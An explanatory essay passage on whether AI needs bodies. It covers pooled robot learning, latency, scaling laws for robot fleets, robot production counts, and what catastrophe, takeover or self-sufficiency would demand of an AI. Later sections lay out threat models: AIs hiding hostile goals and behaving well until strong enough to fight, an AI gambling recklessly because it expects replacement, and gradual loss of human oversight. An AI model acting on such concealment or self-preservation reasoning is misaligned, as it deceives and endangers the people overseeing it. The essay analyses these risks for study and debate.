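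A different test gives the best evidence that skill moved from one body to another. The researchers gave Google's robot tasks with objects and skills that appeared in the WidowX arm's data but not in its own. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data, completed 27.3 per cent of these tasks, while RT-2-X completed 75.8 per cent. When the researchers trained RT-2-X without the main WidowX dataset, it completed only 42.8 per cent. So the Google robot apparently gained some skills from data recorded on the WidowX arm.

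Pooling didn't help with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, where RT-2 scored 62 per cent and RT-2-X 61. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that RT-2's web training had already made it good at handling these. A smaller version of RT-2-X scored 48.7 per cent on the transferred skills when it started from a web-trained model and zero when trained from scratch. Robot experience seems to have been useful mainly to a model that could already recognise the objects.

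These results are from 2023 and are little evidence of how well robots perform today. The comparisons between models are more lasting evidence, because they show that a model can sometimes use one body's experience in another. But all the robots in the main experiments were arms with grippers. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test robots with very different sensors or actuators, or types of robot absent from the training data, and they had no rule for predicting when pooling would help.

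Pooled experience weakens the objection that an AI has no hands, because it makes physical skill depend less on having a body. A model can learn from robots that belong to other people, and a new robot can begin with what earlier ones learned. But some robot still has to attempt a task before there is any experience of it to pool.

### What sharing costs

Robots that share a model also share its mistakes. Suppose a fleet has a thousand robots, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten robots fail each day, and the owner can keep a few spares. If every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, no robots fail on 99 days out of a hundred, and the whole fleet stops on the other day. The average number of failures is the same, but spares don't help if they run the same model. Sending each update to a few robots first would catch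 some of these faults, but the rest of the fleet would learn more slowly.

A mistake in recording what happened can spread in the same way. Google's researchers first counted a grasp as successful if the gripper had not closed completely, which suggested it was holding something. That check often missed thin objects. If the researchers had relied on it alone, the network would have learned from every arm that good grasps of thin objects were failures, and adding arms would only have supplied more examples of the same error. They added a second check that compared photographs of the bin taken before and after the arm dropped whatever it was holding.

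Accurate data can also leave something out. All 800,000 attempts took place on flat surfaces, so Levine and colleagues thought the network was unlikely to do well on shelves or in narrow spaces. Another 800,000 attempts with the same bins might have made it even better at bins, but a few thousand at a shelf would probably have helped it more with shelves, just as the thermometer in the shade adds more than another one in the sun.

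Pooling data across types of robot can also make a small network worse at controlling one of them. With RT-1-X, the success rate on Google's robot fell from 92 to 73 per cent because some of what the network learned from other bodies didn't fit that one. The larger network avoided nearly all of that loss, but it was too big to run locally as RT-1 did. RT-2 ran on a cloud service that the robots reached over a network. A robot with a model like that can draw on the experience of many other bodies, but if its connection fails in the middle of a task, it can no longer use the model to decide what to do next.

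## What many bodies can do at once

How much an AI gains from extra bodies depends mostly on the job, and partly on how it controls them. Suppose a city uses twenty robots to test the tap water in a thousand flats. If each robot takes fifty flats, collecting the samples takes about a twentieth of the time one robot would need. But if the water has to stand in the pipes overnight before a test, the twenty robots still have to wait until morning.

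### One controller, copies or a mixed team

A single controller could run all twenty robots, receiving every camera image and sending every command. Or each robot could have its own copy of the same model. The robots could also belong to several companies, run different software and cooperate by exchanging messages.

| Arrangement | Delay | Agreement | Common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | Every reading and command has to travel | There is only one plan | If the controller or its network fails, every robot stops |
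| Copies of one model | Each robot can react at once, but sharing news takes time | The copies reason alike but know different things | A flaw in the model affects every robot, while a broken computer stops only one |
| Different systems | As with copies, plus time to negotiate | Their owners may want different things | They are less likely to share a flaw, but may misunderstand each other |

Copies of an AI begin to differ as soon as they see different things. If one finds that a lift is broken, the others don't know until it tells them. Copies that reason alike can also fail to coordinate. When two meet in a narrow corridor and both follow the rule "let the other one pass", neither moves. They need a rule that treats them differently, such as letting the robot with the lower serial number go first.

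Zhu and Cai describe open protocols that let agents from different suppliers exchange tasks, but point out that compatible messages don't make it safe to delegate work to a stranger's agent. Separate agents can also act together without robots, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in.

Decisions don't necessarily get worse when no central controller collects all the information. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, simulated robots that had to decide whether a floor had more black tiles or more white ones. In one version, every robot's vote reached all the others, and the majority decided. In another, robots could hear only their neighbours and exchanged opinions until they all agreed. In a third, they also kept inspecting the floor while they exchanged opinions. When the robots couldn't collide, all three methods were about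 equally accurate. This was an easy case for local control, though, because the robots only had to agree on an answer, not coordinate their movements.

### Why distant bodies need their own controllers

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a robot is 10,000 kilometres from its controller, a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to get there and back, however capable the model is. The model and the network equipment add further delays.

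In a tenth of a second, a glass that slips from the robot's hand falls about five centimetres, and a legged robot that corrects its balance 500 times a second would miss 50 corrections. Prediction helps a little. People use it to balance a broom on one palm, although they take a tenth of a second or more to react. But nobody can balance a pencil that way, because it falls too fast, and no controller can react to an unexpected shove before data about it arrives.

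The fast corrections therefore have to come from a controller in or near the body. Slower decisions can be made remotely, as they were when RT-2 ran on a cloud service.

This division of labour means the "one mind" is partly several minds. The local controllers act on readings that the centre hasn't received, and if the connection fails, they have to carry on or stop without it. Two distant sites can also make conflicting decisions before a message from one reaches the other, such as promising the same spare pump to two customers.

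Delays matter more to a mind that thinks faster. For an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a delay of 100 milliseconds takes up as much thinking time as ten seconds does for a person. If that AI had bodies on several continents, it would have good reason to put a copy of itself near each group of bodies and let the copies make most decisions separately.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

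Many bodies also bear on a well-known argument about how fast a very intelligent AI could change the world. The Technium's *Thinkism*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, attacks a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours and e-mails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced ones. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism". His argument runs roughly as follows:

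1. Nobody has enough data to solve problems such as ageing, however cleverly they think about the data that exist.
2. Getting more data requires experiments.
3. Many experiments, especially on living things, take days, months or years, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell.
4. So even a superhuman AI wouldn't solve these problems at once.

Computer simulations don't remove the difficulty, because someone has to check them against real cells, which grow at their usual speed. Physics has the same problem. Kelly says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

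The argument is sound, though limited, and is consistent with titotal's point about the falling apple. Protein folding turned out to be a mixed case. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since predicted the shapes of most known proteins, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Kelly then concludes that "you can relax", which doesn't follow. He has shown that some physical work takes time, but not how much of such work a given project needs. A mathematical proof needs almost none, while testing whether a drug lets people live to 120 could take most of a lifetime. Kelly also accepts that AI will speed up science, so the disagreement is about how much of the work can't go any faster.

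### A model of the time a project takes

A project's time has three parts, and each responds differently to a faster mind and to extra bodies:

total time = thinking/s + sequential physical work + divisible physical work/n

Here, s is how many times faster the mind thinks, and n is the number of bodies. Bodies can share divisible work, such as filling a thousand vials. Sequential work, such as breeding a second generation of mice from the first, has to happen in order.

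Suppose a project requires 40 weeks of thinking, 20 weeks of sequential physical work and 40 weeks of divisible physical work:

| | Thinking | Sequential | Divisible | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mind, one body | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Mind 100 times faster, one body | 0.4 | 20 | 40 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary mind, 100 bodies | 40 | 20 | 0.4 | 60.4 |
| Mind 100 times faster, 100 bodies | 0.4 | 20 | 0.4 | 20.8 |

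Kelly is right about the AI with one body, which thinks a hundred times faster but finishes the project less than twice as fast. If it also has a hundred bodies, it finishes almost five times as fast.

Faster thought and more bodies complement each other, because each becomes more valuable once the other has removed its share of the delay. Going from one body to a hundred cuts the total time by 40 per cent for an ordinary mind and by 66 per cent for the fast mind. Output rises from 0.5 projects a year to 0.9 for the ordinary mind, and from 0.9 to 2.5 for the fast one.

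No amount of either gets the project below 20 weeks. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, apply to robots as well as computers. If a share σ of the work has to happen in order, then N workers speed up the whole job by a factor of

N / (1 + σ(N − 1)),

which can never exceed 1/σ. In the example σ is 0.2, so the limit is a factor of five, and with N = 100 the formula gives 4.8, as in the table.

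A more optimistic formula, Gustafson's law, applies when extra workers take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. The gain is then

N + (1 − N)σ.

With the same numbers, a hundred workers do about 80 times as much as one worker in the same time. An AI with a hundred laboratories can't make a mouse grow up faster, but it can study a hundred groups of mice at once. This helps a lot if it has a hundred separate questions to answer, and much less if each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

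Better planning can sometimes shorten the sequential part too. Suppose the 20 weeks consist of four growth tests of five weeks each, and each test chooses between two options. If the AI can reliably predict two of the results from what it has read, it needs only two tests, which take ten weeks. If it has plenty of bodies, it can try all 16 combinations at once and finish in five weeks. This takes 16 set-ups, compared with eight if it tested one pair at a time. The number rises quickly with more choices, and ten would require 1,024 set-ups instead of 20. Running the tests at once also doesn't work if a later test needs something that an earlier one produces, such as the mice's grandchildren.

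Some delays come from human procedures rather than physical processes. A project may wait weeks because a committee meets once a month or a permit is late. This can delay an AI as much as waiting for cells to grow, but people could remove such delays if they wanted to.

### Searching, lifting and getting in the way

For some tasks, a hundred bodies do the divisible work a hundred times as fast as one, as the time model assumes, but for others that assumption is badly wrong.

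When robots search a large area, the ground they cover can grow nearly in proportion to their number. If each robot has its own field, the robots don't interfere with one another, and twice as many search twice as much ground in an hour. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues add the condition that the area and the number of things to find must grow with the group. Twenty robots looking for a set of keys in one small garden would soon be searching the same places.

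If each robot can lift 25 kilograms, lifting a 100-kilogram load takes at least four robots. A fifth is useful as a spare, but carrying two such loads at once takes eight. Hamann and Reina give examples from experiments, including sticks that take two robots to pull out and a gap that three robots can cross by joining together. The joined robots can cross because they have more grip and a longer base, and no number of separate robots could do the same.

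Work in a single room is different again, because each extra robot gets in the way of those already there. Hamann and Reina describe this with a formula from computing called the Universal Scalability Law:

speed-up = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)).

In this formula σ stands for time lost queuing for something shared, such as a doorway. The new term, κ, is the cost of keeping the robots out of one another's way. It is multiplied by N(N − 1) because every robot may have to deal with every other. With σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.005, for example, the formula gives:

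| Number of robots | Speed-up over one robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 |

A hundred of these robots get less done than five.

Simulations show the same rise and fall. In the floor-tile task, a single robot judged correctly about 60 per cent of the time when 52 per cent of the tiles were the same colour. If the robots could pass through one another, a majority vote of 25 would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. When Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues made the robots solid, accuracy rose only until there were about 10 to 15 of them and then slowly fell, because robots stopped inspecting tiles while they turned to avoid one another. The fitted curve peaked at about 13 robots, with an accuracy of roughly 76 per cent.

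Real robots can jam in much smaller groups. In *Collective clog control* (Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues, 2018), robots dug clumps of magnetic plastic balls out of a tunnel three robots wide. According to Georgia Tech's *More Workers Working Might Not Get More Work Done*, up to three robots worked well together, but a fourth caused a jam that stopped the digging.

Aguilar and colleagues found a way to reduce jams by watching fire ants, which dig tunnels barely wide enough for two. In groups of about 30 ants, between a fifth and a third never entered the tunnel in 48 hours, and others turned back without soil when they met a crowd. The researchers tested a version of each habit in robots. Under one rule, some robots entered the tunnel less often than others. Under the other, any robot that failed to reach the digging site within a set time turned back. With four robots, both rules worked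 better than sending every robot straight back to dig. The bodies and the tunnel were the same, so the size at which a group jams depends partly on how the robots are controlled.

Average results can hide how suddenly a group of robots jams. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, simulated robots that pushed scattered objects to a goal. Groups of about six did best. With ten or more, some runs succeeded and others jammed. They found a similar split in a simulated warehouse, based on a system under development in which hanging robots carry goods along rails. Deliveries rose with the number of robots sent in, up to about 10,000 robots an hour. Above that rate, some runs still worked at full capacity while others, with robots sent in at the same rate, delivered almost nothing.

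An owner who keeps adding robots until average performance stops improving may bring the fleet close to collapse. Kuckling and colleagues warn that such a fleet could run well for a long time before it suddenly jams. Their evidence comes from simulations, so the numbers may not apply to real warehouses.

### When control adds up

Empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its own later sensor readings, is another way to compare these cases. The robot on the open grid had five possible results, or about 2.3 bits of empowerment. Two such robots on separate grids can produce 5 × 5 = 25 joint results, which doubles the empowerment to 4.6 bits. A hundred robots on separate grids have 232 bits between them.

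This holds only if the controller can give each robot its own command and see where each one ends up. If it can only broadcast one command to all hundred robots, there are five possible results, and the controller has 2.3 bits of control, the same as with one robot. It can move a hundred times as much weight, but it has no more choice about where the weight goes.

When robots affect the same thing, their combined control can be less or more than the sum of what each has alone. Suppose two robots stand at separate switches, and either switch can turn the same lamp on or off. Each robot alone has one bit of control over the lamp, and so do the two together. If a gate is so heavy that it takes both robots to open it, each robot alone has zero bits of control over it, and together they have one.

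Another body can even reduce a robot's control. If robots with different owners share a building, one that parks in a doorway can trap another in the room.

### Several hundred million copies

To run many bodies, an AI would also need enough copies of itself or one fast enough controller. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky bases his estimate of several hundred million copies on a short calculation.

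One estimate is based on the assumptions that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ basic calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for one year, a number equal to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

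Both inputs came from *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's report estimating the computing such a system might need. Karnofsky adjusted them for an AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036. He assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate for running, but keeping his figure for training, would give about 30 million copies. He says that using the report's central estimates throughout would give more copies, but at a later date. The result therefore depends heavily on guesses about a system that nobody had built when he wrote. The calculation is most useful as a method, since anyone who knows how much computing a real model takes to train and run can use those figures instead.

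Most copies of an AI's mind would have no robot. In the time model, they help with the thinking but don't increase n, the number of bodies. For an AI with 300 million copies and a hundred robots, n is a hundred, though the copies could also use software and hire people.

Even the thinking doesn't go 300 million times faster, because some thoughts depend on earlier ones. If a tenth of the 40 weeks of thinking has to happen in order, no number of copies working at ordinary speed can finish it in less than four weeks. They could work on millions of different problems in that time, which would increase the amount of work done without shortening the four weeks, as in Gustafson's law.

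### Whether many agents beat one with the same computing

A fair test of a group of cooperating AI agents against a single one gives both the same amount of computing. Companies often present groups as better, but a group uses more computing. A single model can also use extra computing, by thinking for longer or by answering several times and taking the most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies with this in mind. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, shows the problem clearly. These are the average results over 14 combinations of model and test:

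| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 67.0% |
| Five separate answers and a majority vote | 74.7% |
| Five agents that debate their answers | 71.5% |

The debate used extra computing and gave a result about three percentage points worse than a vote among the five answers the agents had given before it started. It still did better than a single answer.

Across the studies, groups of agents scored an average of 4.2 points below a single model that had several attempts or a comparable budget. The groups did worse in eight of the study averages and better in one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for three families of models and five ways of organising the agents. With the same amount of thinking allowed, the single agent matched or beat the group unless its ability to use the material it was given was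 impaired badly enough.

When agents read each other's answers, the amount of text they process grows faster than the number of agents, because the number of pairs does. Suppose five agents each answer twice and read everyone else's first answer in between. If half the text in an ordinary attempt is the question and half is the answer, the five agents process as much text as 20 separate attempts, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula. Ten agents process as much as 65.

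Agents can also talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round of discussion, 30 per cent of the agents who are wrong become right, while 10 per cent of those who are right become wrong. After one round, a group that starts with 60 per cent of its agents right improves to 66 per cent, but a group that starts at 80 per cent falls to 78. At these rates, discussion moves any group towards 75 per cent right, so a group that starts above that level gets worse.

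The better case for a group is that its members can know different things. If all the agents have read only the same question, their messages can't add information about the answer, although the extra thinking may still help. Suppose instead that three agents each see a different tossed coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Two of them can only guess even if they share what they see, but all three together can work out the answer. Twenty robots in twenty different flats are in a similar position, since each has readings the others lack.

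But agents with different information benefit from it only if they pass it on and use it properly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an openly available model on the Hidden Profile task, in which each agent held different evidence. Debate did better than a method that pooled separate answers and used less computation. But it did worse than a placebo version, in which the content of the messages didn't match the case, and worse than random guessing among the four options. The test covered one model on one task, and a stronger model may well do better.

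How a group is organised also matters. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one small model directed several specialised ones on tasks that required tools such as search. These groups could beat a much larger single model, even one with the same kind of access to tools. The directing model's ability mattered more than that of the specialised models. But comparing small models with large ones doesn't show whether a single agent would have done better than the group with the same amount of computing.

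Five agents working in parallel can finish sooner than one agent that does the same amount of computing in sequence. An AI deciding where to send twenty robots before a flood arrives might sensibly accept a slightly worse plan to get it an hour sooner.

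## What different catastrophes would require of an AI's body

How much of a body an AI would need to cause a catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. Arguments about this often fail to distinguish between an AI causing mass harm, taking control from people, and surviving without them, though each could happen without the others. A wrong command to a power grid might kill thousands of people while the survivors stayed in control. An AI that ran a country could still need people to repair its servers. If an AI could do those repairs itself, it might survive without people and never harm anyone.

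| Outcome | Sensors | Actuators | Human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Possibly very few | At least one that can start something large | Anything from none to a willing accomplice |
| Taking control | Continuing information about what people are doing | Lasting influence over institutions, money, infrastructure or force | A great deal, unless machines replace it |
| Surviving without people | Readings from the whole supply chain | Machines for every necessary physical job, including making more machines | None afterwards, but probably a lot beforehand |

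### How harm would have to spread

Sienicki and Sienicki set out the links that could connect an AI to a permanent disaster for humanity:

1. An AI contributes to a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. Those effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
6. People can't preserve or rebuild what they would need to recover.

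They offer this as an illustration, since some links may happen together, but they want separate evidence for each. A test in which a model does something dangerous may support the first link but provide no evidence about the last.

The AI's own body matters most at the second link, where the AI needs an actuator or a person who acts on its output. After that, the harm may spread through systems that belong to others. When one part of a power grid fails, for example, the extra load can bring down other parts without an AI directing anything. As with the match in the dry forest, starting the harm takes far less control than steering it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the AI needn't even be running once the harm is spreading.

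Whether people stop the harm depends largely on their own sensors and actuators. If a town's engineers can see that the pumps have failed and can work them by hand, the town may get through a fault that would leave another town without water. So an AI with a small body can cause mass harm, but only if it reaches something that spreads and that people can't contain.

Killing everyone is much harder, because the harm would have to reach people who live far apart and depend on different things. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from two other permanent outcomes, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. For outcomes that follow a catastrophe, they write the probability as

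P(permanent outcome after a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if the catastrophe happens. They don't estimate either number. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent and Q were 95 per cent, the result would be 0.5 per cent. Someone who argues only that a catastrophe is likely has therefore left out a factor that could change the answer twentyfold. The total risk also includes permanent outcomes that arrive without any catastrophe.

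### Control with and without a fight

An AI can cause harm with a single action, but to keep control of people it would have to continually monitor them and respond to what they do. By Ashby's law, one mind with a few channels couldn't do this in detail for millions of people, so an AI would need officials and police, or machines in their place, to do most of the regulating.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay describes a sudden takeover. He expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Hostile AIs would mostly behave well in the meantime, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. People could still shut down the AIs' servers, so the AIs would first need property of their own, where they could also build robots and military equipment. The AIs have no bodies at the start of his argument, but in most versions of the scenario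 they have many by the time they fight.

Control could also pass to AI gradually, without violence or robots. Suppose a city council lets a model decide which water pipes to replace because it does this more cheaply than the city's engineers. The engineers retire and the council doesn't replace them. Ten years later, the council still has the legal right to overrule the model, but nobody on the staff can tell when it should. Sienicki and Sienicki worry that many such choices, each reasonable, could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change course.

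In this example, the model's body is the council, which acts on what the model writes, so lacking hands wouldn't hold the model back. But the council hasn't lost control permanently if it can hire engineers from elsewhere, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment. Anyone claiming that the loss was permanent would have to explain why nobody could train new engineers, or why people who saw the problem couldn't act on it.

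### The work that keeps a server running

*Self-sufficiency* is the ability of AI systems to keep their hardware, power and supply chains going without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, whose report Karnofsky used to estimate the number of copies, has written about self-sufficient AI in this sense, as a population of AIs that could carry on if people were gone. No AI is close to this today, because people do physical work at every stage. Here is a rough guide to how soon an AI would notice if they stopped:

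| Work | What people do now | When its absence would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Supply fuel, run power stations, mend lines | Hours to months |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and chillers | Minutes after a serious fault |
| Repairs | Replace failed chips, disks and power supplies | Days to years |
| Transport | Move fuel, spare parts and materials | Days to months |
| Chip making | Operate and service the factories | Years, once spares run out |
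| Mining and refining | Produce metals, silicon and chemicals | Months to years, as stocks run out |

Some of these limits would take years to matter. If a tenth of the working chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after about six and a half years. An AI that could spread its work across the surviving chips would slow down before it stopped. Electricity is more urgent. Solar panels need no fuel, but a grid that relies on gas or coal soon needs more, and a storm can bring down the power lines from either.

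Chip making is probably the hardest part to replace. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to build, and ASML depends on a long chain of suppliers. An AI might manage with older, simpler chips, which would shorten the chain, but it would still need factories, very pure materials and the machines used to build chipmaking equipment.

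If even one step of this work requires people, it can limit or stop the rest. Suppose robots can build every part of a new robot except one, which only people can make, and people make a million of that part a year. The fleet can grow by at most a million robots a year, however quickly the robots do everything else. If people stop making the part, the fleet shrinks once its stockpile is gone. Likewise, a power station that runs itself except for one repair every few years still needs people to keep it running.

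### Counting the robots

The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) that the number of industrial robots in use reached five million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 59 per cent of them in China. The total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones.

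The world has about 3.6 billion workers, or 720 for every industrial robot. If the number of robots doubled every year, matching the workforce would take

log₂(3.6 billion / 5 million) ≈ 9.5 years.

A stock of five million robots growing at 9 per cent a year would double in about eight years and reach 3.6 billion in about 76. Doubling it in one year would require five million new robots, plus replacements, but the federation expects installations to rise to only 806,000 a year by 2029.

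The number of robots grows at a yearly rate of b − d, where b is the number built each year for every robot in use and d is the share that wears out. In the federation's figures, b is about 0.13 and d is about 0.04, so the growth rate is about 9% a year. To double the stock in a year at the same rate of wear, b would have to rise to about 1.04, eight times what it is now. Robots also don't do all of that building now, because people still run the mines, design the factories and install the machines.

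An industrial robot isn't equivalent to one worker. A welding arm may outperform several people at one joint on a car body but can't walk across the factory to clear a blocked drain. A machine that could do any manual job might run 140 hours a week, and at human speed it would do the work of three and a half people on 40-hour weeks. At a quarter of human speed, it would do less work than one person.

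Humanoid robots are meant to be closer to general workers, but there are far fewer of them. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's count of about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use. Many of the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to improve AI models, and carmakers were testing only a few robots, or a few dozen, per plant. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints the federation's release, the 7,000 are full-size robots over 140 centimetres tall, and most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. When they do, the supply chain still depends on a human worker, who may be in another city.

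Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of robot. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites 14,400 shipped by Chinese makers in 2025, about 80% of the world total, which implies roughly 18,000 worldwide. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports the research firm Counterpoint's count of over 22,000 for the first half of 2026, while WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports a rival firm's count of 19,100 for the same period. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects to its rival Agibot counting robots on wheels.

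On the broader counts, makers shipped fewer than 60,000 humanoids in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, about one for every 60,000 workers worldwide. Few were doing the work that keeps an AI running. In Counterpoint's figures for early 2026, reported in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), entertainment accounted for 33.6 per cent and data collection and research for 27 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for manufacturing and 4.9 per cent for logistics. In the third quarter, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

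These small numbers are growing fast, though. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. Bank of America forecast 90,000 for 2026 and 1.2 million for 2030, a doubling about every 13 months, but its 2026 figure already looks too high given Counterpoint's. WAM's source expects about 60,000 in 2026 and half a million in 2030, a doubling about every 16 months. These are forecasts of what customers will buy from factories that people run, so they don't show how fast robots could build one another.

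An AI without people could also be self-sufficient without matching the whole workforce, because most people work to feed, teach, house, treat or entertain other people. Suppose it needed only 1 per cent of the workforce's labour, or 36 million workers. Starting with 50,000 humanoids, each as useful as a worker, it would again need about 9.5 doublings. Today's humanoids aren't nearly that useful, and nobody knows whether 1 per cent is right. But the calculation shows that even a much smaller target can be a long way off when so few existing robots are suitable.

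### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine how fast physical production could grow. They expect it to grow in three stages.

In the first stage, AI does the design, planning and management, and directs people who still do the lifting and assembly. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that, with current physical technology and all the thinking automated, this machinery could reproduce itself about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, which uses very small machines to assemble things from tiny parts. They argue from biology, and from the way costs fall as producers gain experience, that such machines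 could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The second stage matters most for self-sufficiency because human labour stops being necessary there. It also has a firmer basis than the third, because the robots and factories would use existing technology. But the one-year estimate is for the whole system. For the number of robots to keep doubling, the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply them must also double or become twice as productive, and any part that robots couldn't make would delay the rest.

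Doubling might also take longer for other reasons. The easiest ore and the best sites get used first. New power lines need land and permission, and people may refuse both. Robots still lack the touch and fine control that many repairs require. The estimate for the first stage also assumes that expert advice is most of what workers lack. But in the biology trial, advice from language models didn't clearly help novices finish. Factory workers may benefit more because they already know their trade, but a tenfold gain would also need materials and equipment that advice can't supply.

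Factories usually get better with practice. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the last, 9.5 doublings would take about 4.4 years. If each took 20 per cent longer, the 9.5 doublings would take about 23 years. A modest difference in this trend therefore matters more than the exact length of the first doubling. Extra intelligence could shorten planning and design, but as in the time model for projects, the sequential physical work would remain.

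Davidson and Hadshar's argument is best read as conditional. If AI could automate all the thinking and robots all the physical work, growth far beyond 9 per cent a year would be plausible. The present figures show that this process hasn't begun, but they don't refute the argument, because neither condition holds yet. The early stages would be hard to miss, unlike a model copying itself onto another server, because satellite pictures would show changes such as new copper mines.

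### Whether needing people makes an AI safe

The person who says that software has no hands often adds that an AI would hardly turn against those who keep its servers on. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An AI's hardware stops working without human labour.
2. An AI with long-term goals needs working hardware to achieve them.
3. So it has a reason to keep people alive.
4. People can also stop it by refusing to work for it.

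Today, an AI that understood its situation and planned ahead would have good reason to avoid killing everyone, because that would end its own supply of electricity. But this dependence gives it no reason to leave people in control, just as a farmer who depends on his cows has no reason to let them run the farm. It also gives the AI no reason to keep alive the many people whose work it doesn't need.

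An AI doesn't need the consent of everyone whose work it depends on. A technician at a power station usually works for wages and may not know which customers use the electricity. People could refuse to work only if they knew what was happening and agreed to act together, and an AI with money could pay some of them to carry on. It would still depend on more people than it employed directly, because technicians need food, doctors and schools for their children.

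People may also depend on the AI, and then each side can threaten the other. Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply and its technicians stop maintaining the servers. If the servers can run unattended for three months but the city has only two days of stored water, the city will probably give in first. If the city has kept hand-operated pumps, the technicians can hold out. The strength of the threat to stop work therefore depends on what Sienicki and Sienicki call independent fallback capacity.

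The argument also assumes that the AI is prudent, but an AI that couldn't survive human extinction might still cause it. An AI whose task ends on Friday doesn't need servers to keep running next year. Another might be wrong about how much it needs people. Even a careful AI could have reason to gamble. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it within a month, so that waiting gives it only a 10 per cent chance of getting what it wants. A reckless attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success would then look better, though it would probably fail and might kill a great many people in the process.

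An AI's dependence on human labour may end, because companies have good commercial reasons to build robots that don't need it. An AI that wanted independence might only have to wait. Perlo and colleagues raise a related worry that the robots' owners would rely less on workers and so have less need to respond to what workers want. Dependence on labour protects people from other people as well as from AI, and the same robots would weaken both protections.

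In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would rely on people only until it had its own infrastructure, and that everyone would then die. Even without hating anyone, it would want the planet's matter and energy for other purposes, and people would be in the way.

A sceptic can accept that dependence might end and still doubt that it would end this way. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads, every new mine, factory and power station needs investors, regulators and customers, any of whom can refuse. Sienicki and Sienicki object more generally that stories about future AI can become more detailed than the evidence warrants. The sceptic has a strong case about the present, since 38,000 humanoids, many of them performing for crowds, could not sustain an independent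 civilisation.

But the years in which an AI still depends on people protect them only if they use that time to find out what its goals are. A patient AI with bad goals would behave well for as long as it needed people, and so would an AI with good goals, so good behaviour in that period is weak evidence of either. The disagreement is then about whether people could learn its goals in some other way, such as by examining how the model works, before robots made their cooperation unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods are nowhere near good enough for that. Someone who expects the physical build-up to take 23 years rather than four has more reason to hope that better methods will be ready in time.

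### Limiting what an AI can reach

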